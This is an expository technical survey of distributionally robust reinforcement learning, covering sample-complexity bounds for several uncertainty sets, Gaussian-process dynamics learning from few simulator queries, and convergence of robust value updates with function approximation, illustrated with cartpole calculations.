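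min{ e^(2ρ/p∧), 1 + 2√ρ/p∧, 2/p∧ } + √ρ/(1−γ).

When ρ is below both (1−γ)² and p∧, this factor is a constant. Theirs is the first KL bound to return to the ordinary rate as the uncertainty set shrinks, as it should, since at ρ = 0 the two problems are the same. For radii between 1−γ and log(1/p∧), they also prove that the worst case needs at least

max{ 1, ρ·e^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²·(1−γ)/p∧ }

times the ordinary rate. In the example, the lower bound is 11 million samples per pair and the upper bound is 60 times as large, so the KL question is not fully settled.

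Once ρ reaches log(1/p∧), which is 6.9 in the example, the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, so the learner only has to discover which next states are possible. This takes only about 1/p∧ samples per pair, or 1,000 in the example, regardless of ε, but the learner then chooses a policy as if the worst possible outcome happened at every step.

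### Other sets and model-free methods

For sets that limit the change in probabilities by a general norm, Wang and colleagues report the same minimax rate as for total variation. For contamination sets, in which the adversary replaces a fixed share of the nominal distribution with any other distribution, they list an upper bound of SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²). They list no rate for optimal transport. In 2025, Chi and colleagues still described tight rates for broad families of sets as an open question.

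The known bounds favour model-based methods. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact sample complexity of ordinary Q-learning as SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for ε below 1, one factor of the horizon more than the model-based rate. The difference is larger with KL sets. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2023 randomised Q-learning method has a bound proportional to 1/(p∧⁶·(1−γ)⁵), and the best later model-free bounds still have either a higher power of 1/p∧ or an extra factor of the horizon. These KL bounds are upper bounds, so the methods may need far fewer samples.

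### Average reward

All these rates grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they give no useful bound for a machine that runs indefinitely and has no natural discount factor. The objective for such a machine is usually the long-run average reward per step. If the pole can fall and stay down, every policy eventually averages zero, so this objective suits a cart that someone resets after each fall.

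The bias span H replaces the horizon. It measures how much less total reward a learner can collect by starting in a bad state rather than a good one, before the reward per step settles to its long-run average. Ordinary learning needs SA·H₀/ε² samples, where H₀ is the span in the nominal model and ε is now the error per step.

*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a robust bound of SA·t²/ε², where t measures how long the starting state continues to affect the system. The proof requires this effect to fade quickly under every policy, and it also limits the radius. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the first requirement with a weaker one, roughly that some policy can move the system between any two states it keeps returning to. Its algorithm solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/√n,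 where n is the number of samples per state-action pair.

In August 2026, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, found the minimax rate for total variation. They first show that a suitable ordinary policy loses at most ρ·H₀ per step in the worst case. If ε is larger than this, ordinary learning is accurate enough. With H_ρ for the span in the robust problem, the rates are:

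- SA·min{H₀, H_ρ}/ε² when ε is above about ρ·H₀
- SA·(min{H₀, H_ρ} + ρ·H_ρ²)/ε² when ε is below it

With both spans at 50, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second rate is 3 million samples per pair, six times the ordinary 500,000. So robustness under total variation can require extra samples. This differs from the discounted result because the sets are different. Shi and colleagues use the same radius everywhere, whereas Yang and colleagues allow smaller radii where the designer trusts the simulator more. With a single radius, the range argument above limits H_ρ to 1/ρ, and the extra term cannot exceed H_ρ. If the adversary is weaker in some states, it can no longer reset the system from every state, and H_ρ can be much larger.

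The algorithm also plans with a discount factor, which is 1 − ε/(3H_ρ) in the robust case. A second version chooses the discount factor from the data when the spans are unknown. In simulations, the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent success rate grew with the spans and the radius as the theory predicts. The theoretical result assumes that, under every policy and every kernel in the set, the system eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts.

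### The cost of a cartpole grid

Dividing each of cartpole's four state variables into 50 bins gives 50⁴ = 6.25 million states. With ten levels of force as actions, there are 62.5 million state-action pairs. The table uses γ = 0.99, ε = 1, ρ = 0.1 and, for KL, p∧ = 0.001. The times assume a simulator that produces a million transitions per second.

| Problem | Samples per pair | Total samples | Simulation time |
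|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁶ | 6 × 10¹³ | 2 years |
| Total variation | 10⁵ | 6 × 10¹² | 72 days |
| Chi-square | 1.1 × 10⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ | 22 to 65 years |
| KL | 1.1 × 10⁷ to 7 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁶ | 22 to 1,300 years |

The same radius does not give the same protection under each distance, so the rows do not show which distance is better. The KL row also uses an optimistic value of p∧. If the simulator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one bin, a bin ten steps away has a probability of about 10⁻²¹, and the KL upper bound becomes meaningless. Halving the width of the bins multiplies every total by 16.

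### What a minimax rate implies for one system

The upper bound holds for every system of cartpole's size, including cartpole. It guarantees a good policy once the learner has 6 × 10¹² samples times an unknown constant and a logarithm. The lower bound applies to the hardest system of that size, which may be very different from cartpole. To prove their lower bound, Shi and colleagues construct two systems so similar that any learner with too few samples has at least a 1/8 chance of picking a bad policy in at least one of them.

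The constants also matter. At γ = 0.99, the lower bound for total variation applies only when ε is at most about 0.049, so it does not cover ε = 1. At ε = 0.049 and ρ = 0.1, the bound shows only that about 440 samples per pair are too few, whereas the rate without its constant would suggest 42 million. The rates are more useful for predicting how the required number of samples changes, for instance that halving ε quadruples it, than for choosing how many samples to collect.

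A real system can need far fewer samples than the worst case. If the simulator is deterministic, for example, one query is enough to learn everything about a state-action pair, so 62.5 million queries cover the whole grid.

The bounds also assume that the grid is the true system, so they leave out an error that more samples cannot remove. Each cell combines many slightly different positions and speeds, and the policy is the same for all of them. Finer cells reduce this error but increase the number of states.

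Tabular methods need so many samples mostly because they treat the cells as unrelated. A million pushes at a lean of two degrees give a tabular learner no information about a lean of two and a half, although the cart behaves almost identically there. For continuous states, Ramesh and colleagues use this similarity to prove bounds that do not depend on the number of states.

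## Learning a continuous model from few simulator queries

Ramesh et al. (AISTATS 2024) use the similarity between neighbouring states to learn a simulator's dynamics from a few dozen to a few thousand queries. They then do all planning on the learned model, so the method suits simulators that are slow or expensive to run.

### The dynamics and the smoothness assumption

The method assumes that the next state has the form

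s′ = f(s,a) + noise,

where f is an unknown function and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For cartpole, f takes five numbers (four state variables and the force) and returns four. The noise has the same shape everywhere, so the learner only has to find f. The uncertainty set is a KL, chi-square or total variation ball of radius ρ around the Gaussian at each state and action.

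To generalise from one state to another, the learner needs a measure of similarity. A covariance kernel k(x,x′), which is unrelated to a transition kernel, provides one for any two state-action pairs x and x′. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) describes two popular choices. The squared exponential kernel is exp(−r²/(2l²)), where r is the distance between x and x′ and the length scale l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The Matérn kernel adds a smoothness parameter ν. Small values of ν allow rougher functions, and as ν grows the kernel approaches the squared exponential.

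Each covariance kernel k defines a space of functions, built from sums of bumps k(x,·), and a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Ramesh and colleagues assume that f belongs to this space, that its norm is at most a constant B, and that states and actions stay within a bounded region. For a Matérn kernel with D inputs, belonging to the space means having roughly ν + D/2 derivatives, or five for cartpole at ν = 2.5. A pole that hits a hard stop violates the smoothness assumption because its velocity jumps.

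### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Its values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the covariance kernel gives their covariances. Before any data, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 everywhere. After one observation y at a point x₁, they become

mean(x) = k(x,x₁)·y/(1+λ) and variance(x) = 1 − k(x,x₁)²/(1+λ),

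where λ is the assumed variance of the noise. With n observations, a matrix K of the similarities between all the queried points takes the place of the single number 1:

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K+λI)⁻¹y and variance(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ(K+λI)⁻¹k(x),

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and each queried point.

Suppose the learner pushes the cart once at a lean of 2 degrees, then fits a model with λ = 0.01 and a squared exponential kernel whose length scale is 5 degrees.

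| Lean | Similarity to 2° | Standard deviation after the push |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.000 | 0.10 |
| 2.5° | 0.995 | 0.14 |
| 7° | 0.607 | 0.80 |
| 20° | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The push removes most of the uncertainty at 2.5 degrees and none at 20.

### Maximum variance reduction

The learner chooses its queries with an algorithm called maximum variance reduction:

1. Fix the covariance kernel and the range of states and actions. Set the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 everywhere.
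2. Find the state and action where the model is least certain. Each state coordinate has its own standard deviation, so the algorithm compares the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Query the simulator once at that state and action.
4. Update the mean and the standard deviations with the observed next state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until n queries are complete, then return the mean as the estimate of f.

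If leans range from −15 to 15 degrees and the first query is at 0, the next two queries are at the two ends. The standard deviation is then largest halfway between the queried points, where it is 0.89, so the fourth and fifth queries are at 7.5 and −7.5 degrees. These reduce the largest standard deviation to about 0.36.

The standard deviations depend on where the learner has queried but not on what it observed there. With a fixed covariance kernel, the learner could therefore choose all its queries before running the simulator.

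The experiments reuse code from a method by Mehta and colleagues, which chooses the queries most informative about the best trajectory rather than spreading them evenly. Even spreading has an advantage for robust planning, because a cart with altered dynamics may leave the nominal cart's best trajectory, but it places many queries in states that no sensible policy would visit.

### Maximum information gain

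How fast the uncertainty shrinks depends on how much there is to learn. The maximum information gain measures this as the most that n noisy observations can reveal about the function:

Γₙ = max over n queries of ½·log det(I + K/λ).

With 100 queries and λ = 0.01, the information is 50·log(101), or about 231, if the queried points are so far apart that none is informative about any other. If all 100 queries go to the same point, it is only ½·log(10,001), or about 4.6, because each repeat adds little.

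Each query adds ½·log(1 + v/λ) to the information, where v is the variance at the queried point just before the query. The total therefore limits the sum of these variances. Since the learner always queries the point with the largest variance, and variances never rise, the largest one left at the end cannot exceed their average. This gives

largest variance after n queries ≤ 2Γₙ / (n·log(1+1/λ)).

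For 100 unrelated points, the right-hand side is 1, so the bound holds even if the model learns nothing. If the function is smooth, Γₙ grows more slowly than n, and the bound falls towards zero as n increases.

### From model error to policy error

The proof turns this bound on the variance into a bound on the reward that the learned policy loses on the simulator.

1. **Model error.** With high probability, the estimate of f is within b standard deviations of the truth everywhere. The multiplier b comes from *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) and grows only logarithmically with the number of queries N. The largest model error e is then of order b·d·√(Γ/N), where d is the number of state coordinates and Γ is the maximum information gain from all N·d observed numbers.
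2. **Two evaluation errors.** The policy's loss is at most the sum of two differences. One is the gap between the learned policy's robust values on the simulator and on the model. The other is the gap between the best robust values on the two. By the robust Bellman equation, each is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in a worst-case mean.
3. **Dual form.** For KL, the dual form leaves the difference between the averages of e^(−V/β) under the true and the learned Gaussian. The proof multiplies it by 2/(ρ(1−γ)) and by an exponential that comes from the logarithm.
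4. **Two Gaussians.** The centres are at most e apart, so the KL divergence is at most e²/(2σ²). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most e/(2σ), and the averages of any function with values between 0 and 1 differ by no more than that.
5. **Covering.** The value function depends on the learned model, so the bound has to hold for every possible value function. The proof picks a collection of functions such that every value function is within 1 of a member.

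Covering the value functions added a factor of S to the early bounds for tabular problems. Here it adds only a factor of e^(1/β₀) for KL, where β₀ is a lower bound on the dual variable. The covering looks unnecessary, because the comparison in step 4 already holds for all value functions at once.

### The three bounds

The table gives the number of queries that Ramesh and colleagues prove sufficient, up to a constant. In it, G stands for b²·d²·Γ, and the last two columns use G = 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and β₀ = 20.

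| Uncertainty set | Sufficient number of queries N | At ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | e^((2−γ)/((1−γ)β₀)) · γ²·G / ((1−γ)⁴·ρ²·ε²) | 1.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Chi-square | ((1+2ρ)/(√(1+2ρ)−1))⁴ · γ⁴·G / ((1−γ)⁸·ε⁴) | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Total variation | ((2+ρ)/ρ)² · γ²·G / ((1−γ)⁴·ε²) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹² |

The KL bound grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ), and the exponent also depends on β₀, which is half the smallest optimal dual variable over all states and actions. This exponential factor is 156 at β₀ = 20, but if the next state's value is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and ρ = 0.1, β₀ is about 1.1 and the factor is about 10³⁹. The last line of the proof also has twice the exponent stated in the theorem, which would increase the factor from 156 to about 24,000.

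Chi-square has the worst dependence on accuracy. Its dual form contains a square root, and the proof uses the inequality |√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y|. A model error of 0.0001 can therefore become an error of 0.01, and halving ε multiplies N by 16, before accounting for any change in Γ. The inequality is tight only when x or y is close to zero, so a more careful proof might do better. Ramesh and colleagues leave this rate as an open problem.

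The proofs contain another factor missing from the theorems, 1/σ². With everything else fixed, a simulator with a tenth of the noise would need 100 times as many queries, so nearly deterministic simulators are again a problem. But less noise also makes each query more informative, so the number of queries needed probably grows more slowly than 1/σ².

### Why the bounds grow as the radius shrinks

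All three bounds go to infinity as ρ approaches 0. The problem then turns into ordinary reinforcement learning, which should not need unlimited data.

For total variation, the cause is a loose step in the proof. The dual variable there can be as large as (2+ρ)/(ρ(1−γ)), which has no limit as ρ shrinks. In the dual form that Shi and colleagues use, the dual variable never exceeds the highest value, 1/(1−γ). With that form, the same argument gives

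loss ≤ γ·e / (σ·(1−γ)²)

at every radius, including 0. The KL proof is loose in a similar way: at small radii β is large and e^(−V/β) hardly varies, but the proof allows it to vary between 0 and 1.

Even under this simpler bound, keeping the loss below 1 at γ = 0.99 requires the error in the mean to be at most about σ/10,000 everywhere. Averaging the noise down that far at a single point would take 100 million samples.

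### What "independent of the number of states" means

The bounds contain neither the number of states nor the width of a grid cell, which is an advantage over tabular bounds. However, Γ depends on N, so N appears on both sides of the inequality, and how fast Γ grows depends on the number of inputs.

For a Matérn kernel, Vakili and colleagues proved that Γ grows as N^(D/(2ν+D)), up to logarithms. With ν = 2.5 and cartpole's five inputs, this is N^(5/10), or √N. Collecting everything else in the KL or total variation bound into a constant C, the condition becomes

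N ≥ C·√N/ε², so √N ≥ C/ε² and N ≥ C²/ε⁴.

The apparent rate of ε⁻² is therefore actually ε⁻⁴. Squaring also changes the constant from 1/(1−γ)⁴ to 1/(1−γ)⁸. For chi-square, the same calculation changes the rate from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻⁸.

In general, the KL and total variation rates are ε to the power −(2 + D/ν). The table uses ν = 2.5.

| System | Inputs (state variables + controls) | Rate | Halving ε multiplies N by |
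|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 + 1 | ε^−3.2 | 9 |
| Cartpole | 4 + 1 | ε^−4 | 16 |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 8 + 2 | ε^−6 | 64 |
| Seven-joint arm | 14 + 7 | ε^−10.4 | about 1,350 |

The result depends heavily on the bound used for Γ. Ramesh and colleagues cite *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which gives an older Matérn rate of N^(D(D+1)/(2ν+D(D+1))). For cartpole this rate is N^(6/7), and the required number of queries would scale as ε⁻¹⁴.

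A better proof cannot remove the dependence on dimension from the model-learning step. Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher showed in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) that finding a point within ε of a function's maximum takes on the order of (1/ε)^(2+D/ν) noisy observations, which is ε⁻⁴ for five inputs (D = 5) and ν = 2.5. Learning the whole function to within ε is at least as hard, because the point that maximizes the learned function is nearly optimal for the true one. However, a good policy might not need a model that is accurate everywhere, and the lower bound does not rule out a method that exploits this.

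For the squared exponential kernel, Γ grows only as a power of log N, so the rate stays at ε⁻² up to logarithms. But the power is D + 1, which is 6 for cartpole. At a million queries, (log N)⁶ is about 7 million, more than the number of queries, so the bound is useless at that scale.

Maximum variance reduction avoids an extra factor in the bound on the model error because its queries don't depend on earlier outcomes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard confidence multiplier for learners whose queries do, and this multiplier grows roughly as √Γ. With it, the same calculation gives a bound proportional to Γ/√N, which does not shrink as N grows in the cartpole example, where Γ is of order √N.

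For cartpole at γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the total variation bound with the Matérn kernel exceeds 10²³ queries, even leaving out b, σ and the constant. The tabular rate for the 50-bin grid was much lower, at 6 × 10¹², but it ignores the error from dividing the states into cells.

The number of regions one length scale wide roughly takes the place of the number of states. There are 32 such regions if each of the five inputs spans two length scales, but 100,000 if each spans ten, and the learner must query most of them before its model is useful everywhere.

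### Experiments on three simulators

The theorems assume that a planner can find the best robust policy for the learned model exactly. If an approximate planner finds a policy whose value on the model is within 0.5 of the best, the bound on the loss rises by 0.5. For the experiments, Ramesh and colleagues used robust fitted Q-iteration, an approximate method that learns from a fixed set of transitions.

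They tested it on Pendulum, in which a motor swings a rod upright, on Cartpole with a continuous force, and on Reacher. The procedure had three stages:

1. Query the simulator by maximum variance reduction and fit a Gaussian process to the change in state at each step, with kernel settings taken from Mehta and colleagues.
2. Run an ordinary controller on the learned model, replace 30 or 50 per cent of its actions with random ones, and record up to a million transitions. The controller was soft actor-critic, a neural network method, for Pendulum and Reacher, and model predictive control, which plans afresh at every step, for Cartpole.
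3. Train the robust policy on those transitions.

For comparison, they trained a non-robust policy on the same transitions with ordinary fitted Q-iteration. They also ran both versions of fitted Q-iteration on data from the simulator itself and tested the ordinary controllers directly.

| Simulator queries | Pendulum | Cartpole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, robust or not | 60 | 150 | 2,000 |
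| Ordinary controller | 10,000 | 2,250 per step | 1 million |
| Fitted Q-iteration on simulator data, robust or not | 1.01 million | 225 million | 2 million |

The reduction in simulator queries is large, but the Cartpole figure overstates it. The baseline recorded only 100,000 transitions, and its controller simulated 2,250 steps to choose each action, which brings the total to 225 million queries. If only recorded transitions are counted, the learned model needed about 670 times fewer queries, rather than 1.5 million times fewer.

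These numbers are also far smaller than the bounds. In five dimensions, a grid of 150 points would have fewer than three values per input, so the model can only have worked because the dynamics are very smooth over the range that matters. The bounds do not explain this success. The standard versions of all three simulators are deterministic, and without noise the factor 1/σ² in the bounds is infinite.

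#### Where robust and non-robust policies part

The researchers then tested each policy in simulators with altered physics and averaged the scores over 20 episodes. For Pendulum, they changed the rod's length or replaced some actions with random ones. For Cartpole, they changed the force by up to 300 per cent and gravity by up to 100 per cent in either direction. For Reacher, they raised a joint's stiffness from 0 to as much as 100, with two different resting positions.

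The robust policy from the learned model scored about as well as the robust policy from simulator data. It generally outperformed the non-robust policies as the changes grew, clearly so for the pendulum's length and Reacher's stiffness. But with random actions on Pendulum, every method except soft actor-critic performed about equally well, so robust training had no visible benefit there.

Ordinary fitted Q-iteration was generally more robust than soft actor-critic and model predictive control even though it has no uncertainty set, so some of the robustness did not come from the worst-case objective. Fitted Q-iteration may have been more robust because its training data contained many random actions and so covered more states.

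#### How the researchers chose the radii

| Test | Radius with the learned model | Radius with simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, changed length | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Pendulum, random actions | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cartpole | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reacher | 0.5 | 0.1 |

For Pendulum, they tried eight radii together with several training lengths and batch sizes, and kept the combination with the best average reward across all or most of the altered simulators. They did this separately for changes in pendulum length and for random actions, and reported scores on the same altered simulators. They also tuned the training settings of the non-robust methods, but tried eight times as many combinations for the robust ones, which favours the robust methods.

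The selected radii show no consistent relation to the mismatch. With simulator data, the best radius for Pendulum was 0.9 for one kind of change and 0.1 for the other. With the learned model, the second kind had the larger radius. In these experiments the radius behaved like a tuning parameter, and an engineer who does not know how the real system deviates could not have tuned it this way.

The comparisons also do not show how much choosing queries carefully helps, because none of the baselines fits a Gaussian process to randomly chosen queries. The evidence therefore supports learning a smooth model and planning robustly on it more than it supports maximum variance reduction itself.

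### Later Gaussian-process methods

Gaussian noise can push a state outside any bounded region, which conflicts with the assumption that states stay within one. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) removes this assumption for non-robust learning. The total reward lost during learning grows roughly as √(Γ·T) over T steps. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and four inputs, that is T^(13/18), so the average loss per step falls towards zero.

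*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects against estimation error by drawing many possible dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and requiring the policy to satisfy its safety constraints on all of them. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, so the policy should also satisfy the constraints on the real system. The number of draws given by the theory is a conservative, worst-case figure. If the data come from a simulator, the method does not account for differences between the simulator and the real system.

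*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (Wu and Ning, 2025) uses an explicit uncertainty set. It assumes that the dynamics are linear, which is a much stronger assumption than smoothness. The disturbance depends on the state and may have several typical values, like wind that is either calm or gusty. A mixture of Gaussian processes learns these modes from data, and the predicted means and variances define the uncertainty set, so the set's size varies with the state. Compared with control based on a single Gaussian process, the method reduced the control cost by 17 per cent in a numerical example and by 4 per cent on a simulated quadrotor.

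### Dynamics that drift

A real machine may change while the learner is collecting data. Old observations then no longer describe the current machine, but the Gaussian process is still fitted to them as if they did. Its standard deviation keeps shrinking even though its predictions can become worse.

Iten and colleagues add a term to the error bound for the total change in the dynamics since the oldest observation in the dataset. They limit it either by deleting all data at regular intervals or by keeping only the most recent episodes. Keeping p episodes out of N, with total drift P, limits the reward lost relative to the best policy for each episode to roughly

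N·√(Γ³/p) + Γ·p^(3/2)·P,

where Γ is the maximum information gain from p episodes. The first term usually falls as p grows, because the model has more data, and the second rises, because more of the data are out of date. For a Matérn kernel, the first term falls only if ν is greater than the number of inputs. With five inputs and ν = 2.5, the bound guarantees nothing.

The practical results are more encouraging. The researchers tested a real radio-controlled car that had to turn and park, gradually reducing its maximum throttle from the 14th episode. By the 30th, the version that deleted old data could still park, but the version that kept everything could not. For larger systems, they replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, because the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations.

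Their method has no uncertainty set and adapts to a change after it is observed, while a robust policy accounts for the change in advance. The two could be combined, because a limit on drift between updates also limits how far the mean of the next state can move, which gives a KL radius.

### Planning on a continuous model

Ramesh and colleagues count simulator queries but leave open how to compute the robust policy. Li and colleagues write that earlier robust methods have finite-time guarantees of reaching the global optimum only when the number of states is finite. Their planning algorithm for mixtures of K simulators needs about 1/ε² samples, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Its error bound includes an additional term that depends on how well a linear function can represent the values.

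The mixture method draws new samples from its simulators throughout planning, which is acceptable when each simulated step takes a microsecond. If a step takes an hour, learning a Gaussian process model from 150 queries is far more attractive, even though the planner that then uses the model has no guarantee.

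## Approximating robust values when states cannot be listed

A Gaussian process can predict the next state anywhere in a continuous space, but the planner still has to solve the robust Bellman equation. With function approximation, the planner repeatedly computes the worst-case update at a sample of states and fits a function to the results. Repeating the update always converges on its own, but may not when combined with the fitting step.

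### How the updates can diverge

Suppose the pole always leans by either one degree or two, and the reward is 0.5 per step at either lean. At γ = 0.99, both states have a value of 50, whatever the adversary does. The planner represents values by the line V = 50 − u·lean, where u is the only parameter to learn, and u = 0 gives the correct value for both states.

In the simulator, the next lean is one or two degrees with equal probability. The adversary has a total variation radius of 0.5, so it can choose the next lean. The planner starts at u = 1, which gives the two leans values of 49 and 48. The adversary always picks the lean with the lower value, so the update at both states is 0.5 + 0.99 × 48 = 48.02. The planner then fits the line to the two updated values by least squares, which gives u = 1.188.

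| | Error at 1° | Error at 2° | Largest error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting line | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| After the robust update | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| After fitting the line | 1.19 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 1.88 |

The robust update reduces the largest error, as the contraction proof guarantees, but increases the average error. The least-squares fit, or projection, does the opposite, and both errors are higher after the pass than before it. Every further pass multiplies u by 1.188, so after 27 passes the line gives a value of about −160 at two degrees.

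Without an adversary, the same procedure multiplies u by 0.891 per pass and converges. It converges because the fit weights the two states by how often the simulator visits them, and the update averages over next states from the same simulator. The adversary breaks this match by moving the system to states that the fit weights too lightly.

In practice, divergence produces value estimates outside the possible range of 0 to 100. Clipping the estimates to that range keeps them bounded but does not make them correct.

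### The 1/γ condition

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that restores convergence for linear functions. The conference version followed a year later as *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014). Let P̂ be the kernel that generates the data. The condition is that some β below 1 satisfies

γ · P(s′|s,a) ≤ β · P̂(s′|s,a)

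for every kernel P in the uncertainty set, every state and next state, and the action that the policy takes. In other words, the adversary must keep every probability below 1/γ times its nominal value.

The proof compares two value functions:

1. At each state, their robust updates differ by at most γ times the average difference between the functions under one of the adversary's kernels. This is the same argument as in the tabular proof.
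2. By the condition, that is at most β times the average difference under the nominal kernel.
3. Weight each state by how often the nominal system visits it. Averaging over nominal next states then cannot increase the mean-square difference.
4. The least-squares fit uses the same weights, so it cannot increase the mean-square difference either.

Each complete pass therefore multiplies the difference by at most β, and the final error is at most of order 1/(1−β) times the error of the best fit.

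At γ = 0.99, the adversary can raise a probability by only about 1 per cent. If a bump that tilts the pole sharply has probability 0.001 per step, the adversary can raise this to 0.00101. Bumps that lower the value by 9 points in the simulator would then lower it by about 9.1 in the worst case. A chi-square radius of about 10⁻⁷ is enough to reach that limit. At γ = 0.9 the limit rises to 11 per cent, but the planning horizon is then only about ten steps.

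The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with two leans, it allows a radius of about 0.005, while the updates converge up to a radius of 0.18. But the real threshold is unknown in advance, and Tamar and colleagues knew of no weaker condition that works for general features. They also constructed an example where the condition fails at only one state and the updates can diverge, even though the planner stores that state's value exactly.

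The first of two exceptions to this limit is for transitions that end the run. If a fall ends the run, the adversary can make falls much more common, but not steep leans. This exception also helps with problems where the only decision is when to stop, such as when to exercise a financial option.

The second exception is averagers, functions that predict a state's value as a weighted average of stored values, such as those of its nearest neighbours. The error of an average cannot exceed the largest error among the values averaged, so the fit never increases the largest error, and the whole pass contracts at rate γ for any rectangular set. But an averager needs stored points close to every state that matters, so the number of points grows with dimension much as the number of cells in a grid does.

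For φ-divergence sets, the condition can fail at any discount factor, a finding Li and colleagues credit to Zhou and colleagues (2023). It can fail because these sets let the adversary multiply a small enough probability by a very large factor. In the earlier example, a KL radius of 0.1 let the adversary multiply a one-in-a-million probability of a fall by about 12,000.

### An early attempt without a model

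The method of Tamar and colleagues follows a policy through the simulator and computes a worst-case mean at each state it visits, which requires knowing the possible next states and their probabilities. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, removed this requirement. They defined the uncertainty set as the unknown nominal distribution p₀ plus any shift x from a known region U, such as a small ball. The worst-case mean then splits into two parts:

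E₀[V] + min over x in U of Σ x(s′)·V(s′).

One sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the first part, and the second part doesn't depend on p₀. This avoids the single-sample bias that affects Q-learning with KL and chi-square sets.

The difficulty is that p₀ + x must be a probability distribution. Since the learner does not know p₀, it cannot rule out shifts that make some probabilities negative. Roy and colleagues measure how far the region extends beyond the valid shifts by a number b. They prove convergence if γ(1+b) is below 1, with a relative error of at most

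γb / (1 − γ(1+b)).

At γ = 0.99, b must be below about 0.0101. The error can be 11 per cent of the largest value when b = 0.001 and 98 per cent when b = 0.005. The number b is zero only if every nominal probability is far enough from 0 and 1. In a large state space, most next states have zero probability from any given state, so b is positive at every radius.

For linear functions, Roy and colleagues needed a technical assumption similar to the one Tamar and colleagues made. For smooth nonlinear functions, including many neural networks, they defined a loss that measures how far the function is from solving the projected robust equation. They then gave gradient methods that converge to a local minimum of this loss. The methods therefore don't diverge, but the local minimum they reach can be a poor solution.

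### What completeness demands

Most later methods restrict the class of functions instead of the adversary. Their central assumption is completeness, which means that applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Fitting then adds no error except sampling noise, and the largest error still contracts as it does in the tabular case.

Completeness is a stronger condition than requiring the class to contain the best robust value function. The class of lines V = 50 − u·lean contains that function, but updating the line with u = 1 gives 48.02 at both leans, and no line in the class has that value at both. Adding an adjustable intercept would fix this example, since two parameters can describe any function on two states.

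Enlarging a function class can make it incomplete. The class that contains only the constant 50 is complete, because the update of 50 is 50. Adding lines with a slope makes the class incomplete, because those lines have updates that it cannot represent. A bigger network is therefore not necessarily closer to complete than a smaller one.

The completeness assumption is hard to check for three reasons. It must hold for every function in the class, including functions that training never produces. It also depends on the unknown kernel and on the shape and radius of the uncertainty set, so a class that is complete at ρ = 0.1 may not be at ρ = 0.2. Finally, a poor fit looks much like noise, because the data usually contain only one next state for each state and action. A partial test is to fit a much more flexible function to the same targets. If this clearly lowers the error on held-out data,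 the original class lacks functions needed to fit those targets.

Even small approximation errors matter at long horizons. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) defines the misfit as the largest error that fitting adds to the update of any function in the class. In the paper's bound, the misfit adds up to 1/(1−γ) times its size to the error in the Q-function, and acting on that Q-function can lose up to 2/(1−γ) times that error in return. At γ = 0.99, with returns on a scale of about 100, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires a misfit of no more than 0.00005.

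### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Even with a suitable function class, the planner has to find a dual variable for each state and action. Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022 for total variation sets, learns the dual variable as a function g(s,a). If the lowest possible value is zero, as it is for a fallen pole, the steps are:

1. Start with Q = 0, and let V(s′) be the largest Q(s′,a) over the actions.
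2. Choose the function g that maximises the average of min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ·g(s,a) over the dataset.
3. Fit a new Q by least squares to the targets r + γ·( min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ·g(s,a) ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 replaces the 200 million separate searches of the cartpole grid with a single fit of g. This works because an unrestricted g can take a different value at every state and action, so maximising the average also maximises each term. Ghosh and colleagues prove the same equivalence for general φ-divergences, with two dual functions instead of one.

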